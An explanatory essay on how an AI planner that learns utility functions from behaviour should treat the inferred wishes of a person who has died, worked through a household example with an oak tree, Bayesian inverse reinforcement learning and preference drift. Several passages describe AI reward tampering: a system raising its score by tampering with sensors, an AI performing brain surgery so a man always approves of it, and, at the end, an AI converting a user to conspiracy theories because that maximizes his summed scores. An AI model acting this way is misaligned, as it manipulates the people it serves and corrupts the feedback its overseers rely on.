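# How an AI planner should treat the inferred desires of people who have died

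## What happens to the AI's model of a person when the person dies

Some proposed AI systems would learn what people want from what they do and say, and choose actions accordingly. Such a system, called a planner, predicts the possible results of each action and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of those results, weighted by their probabilities. The scores come from a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for those a person prefers. The planner can't observe this function directly, so it estimates one for each person from her choices and words. This estimate is her inferred utility function. When she dies, the estimate stays in storage, and the usual mathematics includes no rule that makes the planner stop using it.

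Suppose an AI planner runs a household for two people, Ada and Ben. Ada likes her study at 23 °C and wants to keep the old oak in the garden. Ben wants the oak felled because it blocks light from the kitchen. The planner has learned these preferences. It heats the study, and it leaves the oak standing because Ada feels more strongly about it than Ben does. After Ada dies, the planner keeps heating the empty study and protecting the oak.

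Heating the empty study is plainly a mistake. Ada wanted a warm room to sit in, which is a conditional desire, one that applies only while its holder is alive. Whether to keep the oak is arguable. She may have wanted the tree to stand even if she wasn't there to see it, and Ben may feel that he owes her that. He may also object to having to cook in the dark. The planner's calculation treats the study and the oak the same way.

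The household is plausible. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports a test of a home assistant that controlled devices such as thermostats, fans and blinds. Some simulated users put comfort first and others wanted the air conditioning to run less. Half of the users volunteered what mattered to them and half waited for the assistant to ask. The assistant served the two priorities unevenly. The test is weak evidence about real homes because language models played the users, and the assistant was also a language model rather than a planner with explicit utility functions. Unlike Ada, even the users who held back could answer a question.

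### The parts of the planner

The planner consists of a world model, an inferred utility function for each person, a rule for combining those functions, and a search over actions.

The world model takes in the history of the planner's actions and observations (thermostat readings, motion sensor data, and what Ada and Ben say to it). It outputs probabilities for the current state of the world and for the outcomes of each possible action. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2012) has the system choose the model q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where h is the history, P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced it, and ρ(q) is a prior weight that favours simpler models. In his toy case, a model yields the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the record 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin model would give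 the same record a probability of 0.125, so the system would choose the first model unless the coin model's greater simplicity raised its prior enough to make up the difference.

Much of what matters to the planner cannot be observed directly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the standard way of handling this, in which the true state of the world is hidden and the system holds a belief over the possible states, which it revises with each observation. A thermometer measures the temperature in the study, but nothing measures Ada's likes and dislikes directly, so whatever the planner has on them is a belief of this kind.

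An inferred utility function uses evidence about one person to assign a number to any course of events, including ones she never experienced. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the general idea as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise, and relates it to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from the behaviour they would explain. If Ada turns the dial to 23 every winter evening, and turns it back up whenever Ben has lowered it, a function that gives a warm study a high number explains her behaviour better than one that gives every temperature the same number.

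In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a less direct method. His system first learns a model of each person that is good enough to converse with. It then describes a possible future to the model of Ada and asks for a value between 0 and 1. Because the model has random elements, the system averages its possible answers, weighted by their probability. Hibbard's reason for this approach is that people describe their own values badly. He cites experiments in which men explained why they had chosen a photograph that they had in fact rejected.

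The combining rule turns one number per person into a single number. Hibbard's basic version averages everyone's numbers, and he compares the 0-to-1 range to "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 to the total. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that infers the payoffs of N humans from their behaviour and then maximises the sum. Ada and Ben's household is the case where N = 2. While the set of people stays the same, the sum and the average rank all options identically. The paper also points out that the humans may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. After Ada dies, Ben can still exaggerate what he wants, but she can no longer respond.

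Finally, the search takes in the predictions and the combined scores and returns an action. For each action a it computes

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [u_Ada(s) + u_Ben(s)] / 2

where the sum runs over the possible results s, and it picks the action with the highest total. Hibbard's planners look further ahead than this: they assume the best available choice at each later step and give less weight to distant scores. The principle is the same. With invented numbers, and supposing that every plan is certain to work, the household looks like this:

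| Plan | Ada's function | Ben's function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the study, keep the oak | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Heat the study, fell the oak | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Leave the study cold, keep the oak | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Leave the study cold, fell the oak | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The planner heats the study and keeps the oak. It does the same on the day after Ada's death, because the table hasn't changed. A more careful designer might have made warmth count only when Ada is in the room. The planner would then turn the heating off after her death, but it would still keep the oak.

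*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) classes the world model as descriptive and the part that chooses actions as normative (it uses the word "planner" only for the second part). It warns that running the two together hides whether a failure comes from wrong predictions or wrong objectives. In the household, the predictions may be perfect. The world model can put the probability that Ada is dead at 1 and correctly forecast an empty study at 23 °C. The planner will still heat the study because her function gives that forecast a high number, so adding sensors would not help.

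### Ada, the model of Ada, and Ada's function

Ada's mind-state is the set of beliefs, desires and memories she has at a given moment, as realised in her brain. The planner's model of her is data consisting of estimates of that mind-state. The planner computes her inferred utility function from the model. While she is alive, her mind-state produces behaviour, which shapes the model and, through it, the function.

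When Ada dies, her mind-state ends because the brain that sustained it has stopped working. The model and the function are stored on a computer and were connected to her only by the evidence she supplied, so when she stops supplying it, they stay as they are by default. A designer can decide to archive the model or remove the function from the list. New evidence can also change them after her death. If Ben finds her diaries a year later and uploads them, the model of Ada changes, her function changes with it, and the planner may then give more weight to protecting the oak than it did in her lifetime.

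This looseness comes from a design choice made for a good reason. Hibbard explains his 2012 proposal with an example about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and counts them as reasonably happy. He is relying on his mental model rather than on anything he currently sees. He wants machines to work the same way because a machine that scored its raw observations could raise its score by tampering with its sensors. The drawback is that a model can stay the same after the thing it represents has died. If the dogs had died an hour earlier, Hibbard would have kept counting them as happy until he opened the kitchen door. The planner's position is odder than his because it may already know about the death. Learning that Ada is dead corrects its belief about whether she is alive but doesn't change the function that represents what she liked.

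The usual way to keep a model of a living person accurate is to keep checking it against them. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that utility depends on a person's mental state, which changes over time, so designers will need to update an AI's goal function at regular intervals. An update for Ben can use new evidence from him. Because Ada has no later mental state to learn about, an update for her can only reinterpret old evidence or add information about what has happened in the world since she died.

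### What "irreversible" adds

Ada was also unresponsive when she slept, and the planner should still have counted her wishes then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives two examples of possible definitions: the irreversible cessation of the organism's integrated functioning as a whole, and the irreversible loss of personhood. Because both require irreversibility, the planner can no longer improve Ada's experience, and she can never tell it that it misunderstood her.

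Neither consequence applies to sleep. Ada's desires are dormant and she will wake up with them, so a sensible planner has the study warm by breakfast. A coma is harder, because perhaps nobody knows whether she will wake. Heating the study in the meantime is still a waste, but the planner has a strong reason to leave the oak alone, because if Ben fells it and Ada recovers, it will be gone when she comes home.

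In advanced dementia, much of the old mind-state may be permanently lost. Ada may no longer remember that there is an oak. But she still feels the cold and settles when the room warms up, so the planner can still improve her experience and learn from her reactions. It could also use a model of someone else to supply her values, as Hibbard's 2015 design does with models of parents or guardians for people who are not competent to supply their own, such as young children.

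A person's mind can also end before her body does. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the whole-brain standard counts someone in an irreversible vegetative state as alive because her working brainstem keeps her breathing. If her mind-state is irreversibly lost, the planner still faces nearly the same problem as after a death, because that is the loss that matters here.

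People who hope that future medicine will revive preserved brains dispute where that line lies, because they think a brain whose structure survives holds a mind that has stopped and might start again. They have some support from philosophers. DeGrazia (2021) writes in *Notes to The Definition of Death* that someone in the suspended animation of a frozen living body "seems neither alive nor dead". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "threshold death" that depends on the resources available to prevent extinction, so the threshold moves as medicine improves.

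### The questions that follow

Suppose nobody can bring Ada back. What can the planner still know about her wishes, now that she provides no new evidence? Which of those wishes should count, and how much weight should they get against Ben's? What number should the planner use for her when it compares plans, given that this number can change how it treats living people? Who may correct the planner, when Ada cannot and Ben has a stake in the answer?

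These questions assume that a utility function fairly represents what Ada valued. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If they are right, Ada's utility for the oak was, even while she lived, a crude stand-in for what may have been a promise to her father or a view about old trees. Her death makes this problem worse because she can no longer explain what she meant.

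Few works address the problem directly. The fullest design treatment is Hibbard's, a few paragraphs in a chapter about learning human values, in which he proposes entering a zero for the dead. The rest of the argument has to come from preference learning, the philosophy of posthumous interests and the law of agency, which mostly deal with other cases.

Two newer papers address related problems. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a will for someone "who can never again be consulted". Their agent starts from instructions that its principal wrote, revised and tried out in simulation while alive, but Ada left no such instructions. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) examines AI personas of the dead that people consult about events after the death, including one that developers assembled from the public books, interviews and speeches of an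 expert who died in March 2026. The living can ignore a persona's advice, whereas Ada's function helps determine whether the tree surgeon comes.

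## Why a person's death does not change the utility function the AI has inferred

The planner used Ada's choices to infer what she wanted, so her death does not change its estimate. But nearly all of those choices concerned a world with her in it, so they reveal little about what she wanted for the world without her. Her death makes this gap permanent because she can make no more choices.

### From choices to a utility function

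Inverse reinforcement learning has a Bayesian version, which keeps a probability for each possible goal instead of settling on one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent statement of it. Applied to the household, the planner starts with a list of candidate utility functions for Ada. It gives each one a prior probability, which is how plausible that candidate is before the planner has seen her choose anything. It then needs a model of choice, meaning a formula for how likely each action would be if a given candidate were correct. The standard formula is known as Boltzmann rationality:

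P(a | U) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

Here U(a) is the value of action a under candidate U, including the value of what follows from it, and the sum runs over every action open to her. The positive number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She nearly always takes the best option when β is large, but chooses almost at random when β is near zero, so her choices then carry almost no information. Using Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of her choices under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

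Economists derived nearly the same formula from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions. In the economists' version, the person always picks her best option, and her behaviour only looks random because the observer can't see everything she sees. If Ada once declines to pay for the tree, she may have made a mistake, or she may have had a reason the planner couldn't see, such as the boiler breaking that morning. If Ada is alive, the planner can ask her which it was.

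The method can work very well when it has data on many choices of the kind it needs to predict. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. The planner has far less data about Ada and her oak.

### The oak after four payments

Suppose the oak has a disease, and each spring a tree surgeon offers to treat it. The planner considers two candidates: Ada values the oak, or she doesn't. It gives each a prior of 0.5. If she values the oak, she pays for the treatment with probability 0.8. If she doesn't, she pays with probability 0.4. (With β set to 1, these figures mean that paying costs her about 0.41 units of utility and that saving the oak is worth about 1.79 to her if she values it.)

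Ada pays four springs in a row. Bayes' rule gives

P(values the oak | four payments) = (0.5 × 0.8⁴) / (0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.4⁴) = 16/17 ≈ 0.94

Each payment is twice as likely if she values the oak, so each one doubles the odds that she does. Four payments raise those odds from even to 16 to 1.

Then Ada dies, and the next spring nobody pays. If the planner takes her death into account, the probability of no payment from her is 1 under both candidates, because she could not have paid regardless of what she wanted. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 16 to 1. The same happens every spring after that, so the estimate stays at 0.94.

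The calculation, which assumes that Ada wanted the same thing throughout the four years, contains no error. It gives the probability that she valued the oak, and nothing that happens in the garden after her death changes that probability. But it doesn't show whether the planner should still use a fact about the past to rank its options.

A designer can use the standard mathematics without considering what happens when a person dies. Rawat and Rust concentrate on decision problems with an infinite horizon, which they describe as the dominant framework in both fields. In these problems, a person maximises a sum of rewards that runs from now to infinity. She may value later rewards less, but she never stops choosing. A designer who wants the model to include her death has to add it separately.

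The planner's design also affects how much of its uncertainty remains. A planner that averages over its candidates would value the oak at 0.94 × 1.79, or about 1.69, on Ada's behalf. But according to Bajgar and colleagues, the systems that researchers have scaled up to real settings generally learn only a single best estimate. Such a planner would store the full 1.79 with no record that it might be wrong, and Ada can no longer make the next few choices that might have exposed a mistake.

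### When the planner mistakes silence for a choice

The estimate stays at 0.94 only if the planner knows about the death. Suppose it doesn't, and treats every spring without a payment as one in which Ada decided not to pay. She would decide that with probability 0.2 if she valued the oak and 0.6 if she didn't, so each missed payment divides the odds that she valued it by three. After three missed payments the odds are 16 to 27, and the estimate is 16/43, or about 0.37. The planner now concludes that she probably never cared about the tree, and it gives Ben the light he wants.

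The planner prevents most of the damage if it allows for a small chance that the person has died. In the middle column below, it gives a 10% chance that Ada died before the first silent spring, and otherwise assumes that she is alive.

| Silent springs | Planner knows she is dead | Planner allows a 10% chance | Planner is sure she is alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
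| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

The estimate in the middle column falls and then recovers. One missed payment could easily mean that she changed her plans. Four in a row, from a woman who had always paid, look more like a sign that she has died, which would explain the missed payments whatever she wanted. If the payments stayed missing for long enough, the estimate would return to 0.94.

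The error can also go the other way. Suppose the tree surgeon's contract renews every spring unless Ada cancels it. A planner that treats her as alive would then count each spring without a cancellation as a decision to go on paying. With the same probabilities, three such springs would raise the odds to 128 to 1 and the estimate to 0.99. Ada would seem to care more about the tree after her death, only because the contract renews by default.

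A planner that mistakes a person's death for a change in her desires sometimes still takes the right action. When Ada was alive, she turned the study dial back up whenever Ben lowered it. Now that she is dead, it stays down. A planner that doesn't know about her death will conclude that she has stopped minding the cold, and will stop heating the empty room. Ben would probably take this as a sign that the system was working, but he is about to lose the oak because of the same reasoning.

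The planner's model of behaviour is misspecified, meaning that it gives the wrong account of how Ada's wishes produce what the planner observes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which misspecified models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors. To improve its model, the planner should count something as Ada's choice only if she could have done otherwise. This rule covers comas and long holidays as well as deaths, but to apply it the planner has to find out which of them has occurred.

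### Three meanings of "Ada's utility"

Suppose the planner knows about Ada's death and keeps its estimate at 0.94. What that estimate implies for the oak depends on what the designer meant by "Ada's utility".

One option is to use a fixed utility function over whole histories. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as u(τ), where τ is a complete trajectory, meaning every state of the world, observation and action from the first step to the last. Ada's death is then one more event in the trajectory, like the arrival of the tree surgeon. Her function might assign a lower number to a history in which she dies at 85 and Ben fells the oak than to one in which she dies at 85 and the oak stands for another century. Her death rules out some histories but doesn't change the function. The function can also represent a conditional desire, such as the one for a warm study.

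The drawback of this definition is that it requires Ada to have a great many preferences. The classic argument for utility functions is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives them from four axioms about a person's preferences. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that she can compare any two gambles over outcomes. If the outcomes include the centuries after her death, then for every pair of possible gardens in 2150, she must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Probably nobody has preferences like that. The planner's function will still contain a number for the oak in 2150, because a utility function must assign a number to every outcome.

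A designer could instead define Ada's utility as a function of her current mind-state. Hibbard starts with a formula of this type, which takes its ratings from the model of the person as she would be at the end of the predicted future. This is appealing while Ada is alive, because the ratings change as she does. Once she is dead, there is no mind-state for the formula to use, so its value is undefined rather than zero. When a program reaches her name on the list, it could stop with an error, skip her, enter a constant or reuse her last rating. The definition doesn't favour any of these, so the designer has to choose.

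Hibbard gave up this formula for a reason unrelated to death. A system that scores the future by asking future people can raise its score by changing those people. His example is an AI that performs brain surgery on a man so that the man will always approve of the AI. Hibbard's solution is to separate the time at which a person judges from the time she is judging. In the resulting third definition, Ada's utility is the rating that a simulation of her gives to a predicted future. The system uses its model of Ada as she is at the time of judging, and the model explores that future through simulated sights and sounds before rating it.

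A simulation of the living Ada can therefore tour the garden of 2060, find that she is no longer there, and still say how much she likes it. The effect of her death depends on the judging time. If the designer fixes it at the last day of her life, the simulation can keep giving verdicts indefinitely. In Hibbard's design, the judging time is the present, and the system regularly relearns its model. Hibbard sets a person's score to 0 if the model predicts that she is dead at the judging time.

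The combination has an odd result. Suppose that on Monday the simulation of Ada assigns 0.9 to a future in which she is long dead and the oak is flourishing. She dies on Tuesday. On Wednesday the system updates its model, and the simulation now assigns 0 to that future and to every other. The system has stopped counting her wish for the oak to outlive her, even though the wish only began to apply once she died.

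A simulation gives the planner no new evidence about Ada, because the system built it from records of her life. Hibbard compares the learned model to long-married people, who can predict how their spouses will finish a sentence. Ben can still do that for Ada, but he relies on what she said while she was alive. If Ada talked about what should happen to the garden after her death, a simulation trained on her conversation may reproduce her view. If she never did, the simulation will still produce a number when the system queries it.

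Where the simulation starts also matters. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the idea of observing people in simulated environments with false memories of their lives. A reader objects in the comments that a person with a different past would have different values. The author suggests starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories, and simulating only her later experiences. For Ada, the latest possible starting point is the end of her life.

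Of the three definitions, the function over whole histories best matches a wish like Ada's, since a person can clearly want something to happen after her death. It also requires the most evidence.

### What Ada's choices leave open

Ada might have wanted the oak to stand for as long as she was there to see it (the lifetime wish), or she might have wanted it to stand whether or not she was there (the lasting wish). Either wish explains why she paid the tree surgeon.

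The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences in value between the options she had. If the lifetime wish and the lasting wish both make paying better than not paying by the same amount, they give each payment the same probability. Their relative odds therefore stay where the prior put them, even after four hundred payments. If the prior was split evenly between the two wishes, the 0.94 divides into 0.47 for each.

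Someone with the lasting wish would pay more if everything else were equal, because she gets more years of oak for her money, but the planner doesn't know that everything else is equal. Suppose a single treatment would save the tree for good, and that Ada has a 95% chance of surviving each year. Let v be the value to her of one year with the oak. If she has the lifetime wish and cares about all the years of her life equally, the treatment is worth v + 0.95v + 0.95²v + …, which comes to 20v. If she has the lasting wish but gives each year 5% less weight than the year before, the treatment is also worth 20v, so she would pay the same price. The 0.95 is her chance of surviving each year in the first calculation and a measure of her impatience in the second. After her death, the utility function for the lasting wish still assigns value to each year the oak stands, while the function for the lifetime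 wish assigns none.

Under the definition in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), behaviour determines a reward function "up to" a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second. Replacing Ada's lifetime wish with the lasting wish is one such transformation, because her payments would be the same under either wish.

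*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives related results for someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the observer knows only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning roughly that her average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero, the observer can in general infer only which action she prefers in each state. If she follows the Boltzmann formula, the error in the inferred rewards has a guaranteed limit, which depends on how often she visits each state. Ada never acted in a state of the world in which she was dead, so neither result directly helps the planner infer her preferences about those states.

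The planner can tell the two wishes apart when Ada makes a choice whose results differ after her death. For example, when she is 85, the tree surgeon might offer her a cheap treatment that lasts twenty years and an expensive one that lasts a century. If she buys the expensive one, she pays for eighty extra years that she can hardly expect to see. She might also leave money in her will for the tree's upkeep. If she would do this with probability 0.5 given the lasting wish and 0.05 otherwise, the bequest raises the planner's estimate for the lasting wish from 0.47 to about 0.90. Clear instructions to Ben, or a remark that the planner happened to record, would also help distinguish the two wishes.

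Even when people make bequests, they act for reasons they have while alive. Ada may have enjoyed being thought of as a friend of trees, or she may have wanted to keep the money from a nephew. The figure of 0.05 is a guess that accounts for motives like these. If it were 0.25, the bequest would raise the estimate only to about 0.64.

While Ada was alive, the planner could have reduced this uncertainty by asking her. Bajgar and colleagues use their method for active learning, in which the system chooses the starting situation for the next demonstration to learn as much as possible. For Ada, that might have meant getting the tree surgeon to quote for both treatments. A planner that is likely to outlive its users has a good reason to ask them such questions early.

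Without answers of that kind, the planner has to extrapolate. Economists do this on purpose, and the results are often useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been very high and had varied little. The economists inferred what car buyers wanted under that tax and used the result to predict what they would do under other taxes. But a Danish buyer facing a lower tax still wants a car, and if the government changes the tax, the economists can check their predictions against what people buy. The planner is extrapolating from Ada's life to a time after her death, when she can no longer do anything that would show it was wrong.

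### Wants, habits and beliefs

So far the planner has known how Ada turns her wishes into actions, because the example supplied the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. A real planner would have to infer this too, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much difference that makes in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is the procedure by which she turns R into behaviour, including all her biases and bad habits. (They call p her "planner", but it is not the AI planner discussed here.) An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

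In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some procedure produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such procedure ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. Ada's four payments are therefore compatible with a wish to save the oak, pursued sensibly, but also with no wishes at all and a fixed habit of paying tree surgeons, or with a hatred of the oak, if she reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy her. No amount of further observation would rule out the last two. Drawing on an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an AI which maximises one of the compatible reward functions can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

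Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the AI. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A fixed habit with no wishes is about as simple as any pair can be. The perverse Ada, whose wishes and procedure are both reversed, takes only slightly more code than the sensible one, because the program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

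The theorem is beyond dispute, but the argument about simplicity is weaker. It requires the sensible account of a person to be well above the minimum complexity, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. For instance, they note that people will pay different prices for the same goods after being reminded of the last digits of their social security numbers, and that a full account of someone's biases would have to say by how much. This shows that the sensible account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument also seems to count equally against using simplicity in physics, since a law that lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists still rely on simplicity.

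The perverse Ada is harder to dismiss. A preference for simplicity counts against her only by the length of a couple of minus signs, which depends on the programming language. The planner has to distinguish her from the sensible Ada because it will act on Ada's wishes without her habits. If it only had to predict Ada, it could ignore the difference, since both versions behave identically. After her death there is no behaviour left to predict, and the only remaining use of the inferred pair of wishes and habits is to act on the wishes.

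Her beliefs raise a similar problem. Perhaps Ada paid because she thought the oak's roots were holding up the garden wall. Levine explains that if an observer already knows what an agent wants, and the agent chooses well under enough different conditions, the observer can infer from its choices how it thinks the world works. But an observer cannot, even in principle, infer both wants and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions. While Ada was alive, the planner could have shown her a survey of the wall's foundations and waited to see whether she paid the next spring. Now it can't, and it may protect the tree for decades because of what she believed about the wall.

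Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They note that people often agree when they judge each other's wishes, and take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and think designers will have to build some of them into AI systems. An assumption that people usually pay for things because they want them would rule out the perverse Ada. It would not distinguish the lifetime wish from the lasting wish, because under either one she paid for something she wanted.

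To estimate whether Ada wanted the tree to outlive her, the planner needs a prior about what people want to happen, after they die, to the things they looked after. If Ada left no bequest, instructions or remarks, the prior has to come from other people. Suppose a survey found that 30% of those who pay to save old trees want the trees to outlive them. The planner's estimate that Ada had this wish would then be 0.94 × 0.3, or about 0.28. The 0.94 comes from Ada's own choices, but the 0.3 comes entirely from strangers and would be the same for anyone else who had paid a tree surgeon.

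## How an estimate of a dead person's wishes goes out of date

Suppose Ada left money in her will for the oak's upkeep, so the planner is confident that she wanted the tree to outlive her. Ten years after her death, it still uses the estimate it made when she died. Whether that estimate is out of date depends on what the designer wanted it to estimate. Nothing that happens after Ada's death can change her last-held wishes, meaning what she wanted shortly before she died. But her hypothetical present wishes, meaning what she would want now if she were alive and knew the present facts, may have changed a lot in ten years.

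While Ada was alive, a designer had little reason to choose between these targets, because her latest wishes were also her present ones. There is a similar ambiguity in medicine. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in many places follow the rule of substituted judgment, under which whoever decides for her should decide as she would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) ties that decision to the values she held when she was last autonomous. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) instead uses a "Counterfactual question" about what she would have decided in the current circumstances if she had the capacity to decide. The two explanations lead to the same answer for someone who lost consciousness last week, but they may lead to different answers for someone who has been in a coma for ten years.

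An estimate of the wishes Ada held when she died doesn't become less accurate if the planner leaves it unchanged for ten years. New evidence, such as her diaries, can improve the estimate, but it would do so by correcting a mistake the planner had been making since the day she died.

### How fast the two targets separate

A random walk gives a rough idea of the speed. In this model, Ada's valuation of the oak would have moved up or down each year by a random amount, unrelated to the moves before it. Suppose that when she dies the planner puts the oak's value to her at 1.79 units, as in the earlier example, with an error variance of 0.01. (The variance is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of a mistake, here 0.1.) Suppose also that each further year of life would have added drift with a variance of 0.04. Independent variances add up, so after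 t years

error variance for her hypothetical present wishes = 0.01 + 0.04t

After ten years the variance is 0.41, so the standard error is about 0.64. The standard error for her last-held wishes is still 0.1.

| Years since death | Last-held wishes | Present wishes, free drift | Present wishes, drift that fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
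| 50 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.35 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the free-drift column implies a chance of about 1 in 400 that after ten years Ada would want the oak gone, and about 1 in 10 after fifty years.

The results depend heavily on the assumed drift model. In the last column, a fifth of any drift disappears each year, as it might for someone who tends to return to her settled opinions, and the error stops growing at about 0.35. The planner cannot determine from anything Ada did in her lifetime which column is right for the years after her death.

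Surveys of living people could show how fast the average person's wishes drift. If researchers asked the same people to value their trees twice, t years apart, and each answer had its own error variance of 0.01, the average squared difference between the two answers would be 0.02 + 0.04t, or 0.06 after one year and 0.42 after ten. The constant 0.02 is noise, and the part that grows with time is drift. But Ada was 85, and by 95 she might still have lived in the house or might have moved to a care home where she never saw the garden. To estimate what she would want at 95, someone has to choose which ten years of life to imagine for her.

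The growing error may not change what the planner does. Drift that is as likely to go up as down leaves the average at 1.79, and a planner that maximises expected utility acts on the average. The extra uncertainty starts to matter when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ada's closest friends valued the oak as much as she did when she died, but now value it at only 0.5. If the planner treats their present view as a guide to hers, with an error variance of 0.25, it should give that view a weight of 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.25), or about 0.62. Its estimate of her hypothetical present wishes then falls from 1.79 to about 0.99. Its estimate of her last-held wishes stays at 1.79, because a change in her friends' views after her death is no evidence of what she wanted before it. If the light is worth 1.4 units to Ben, and the planner counts Ada and Ben equally, it keeps the oak if it follows her last-held wishes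 and fells it if it follows her hypothetical present ones.

### New facts and new values

Suppose the disease has now hollowed out the trunk, and pupils from a new school walk under the tree. It seems obvious that Ada would no longer want the oak left alone. The planner can conclude this without supposing that her values have changed.

Suppose Ada's function assigns 1.79 to the oak standing, 0 to it being felled, and −500 to a child being badly hurt. If the oak has a 1% chance of falling on a child, leaving it up is worth 1.79 − 5 = −3.21, so she would prefer to fell it. Felling becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 0.36%. The planner only has to update its predictions, because her function ranks outcomes. A stored rule about actions, such as "Ada doesn't want the oak felled", would have gone out of date when the school opened.

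A designer can therefore choose a middle option, in which the planner applies the values Ada last held to present facts. This seems the most attractive option because it protects the schoolchildren without having to predict who Ada would have become. But it requires the planner to separate her values from her beliefs, which can fail in several ways.

The planner took the −500 from what it knows of people in general, because none of Ada's payments to the tree surgeon involved a child. That is harmless when the question is children's safety. But suppose the new fact is that a neighbour could heat her own house with solar panels if the oak were gone. Ada may never have compared a tree with somebody else's heating bills. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready. If that is right, Ada may have had no last-held preference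 on the matter, only reasons and values from which she could have formed one.

Part of the 1.79 may also rest on her belief about the garden wall, and freezing the whole figure would keep that belief in the estimate even after a builder had disproved it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in what a person wants, and they treat someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten similarly. But they add that even if a learning method separated beliefs from preferences, someone would still have to decide whether the AI should judge events by correct beliefs or by the ones the person held.

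Finally, learning a fact can change what a person values. If a branch had injured a child Ada knew, she might have stopped loving the tree as well as learning that it was less safe than she thought. How much she changed could depend on who told her, and when. The online post *Alignment* proposes instructing an AI to do what a person "would have wanted" after careful thought. One commenter lists similar objections, including that a person's mood on hearing an argument can affect whether she comes to trust it. Other commenters grant that the process has no single end point but think it would still produce good results, and one suggests extrapolating only moderately, while the answers remain stable. For Ada, that would mean telling the simulated Ada about the trunk and the school, but not simulating ten more years of her life.

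The planner can test this separation against its own records. While Ada was alive, she received plenty of news, such as the first diagnosis of the disease or a rise in the tree surgeon's prices. For each item, the planner can keep her earlier function fixed, update only the facts, and check whether the result predicts what she did next. If the predictions are usually right, that is some reason to trust the method for facts that arrived after her death. If they are often wrong, the news may well have changed more than her beliefs. The planner will probably have only a few such tests involving trees, because they all come from one lifetime.

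### When the AI can change what it will later serve

The random walk treats preference change as something that merely happens to people. A planner that lives with Ada can cause it. Carroll and colleagues set out a model for this, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The ordinary version, without the "dynamic-reward", is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states. Each θ in Θ covers whatever affects a person's judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each comes with its own reward function. The transition probabilities become

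T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

so an action can change the world, the person or both.

Different versions of one person can give the same event different scores. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, he scores each showing at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the material has converted him, he scores each further showing at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because over three steps −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10.

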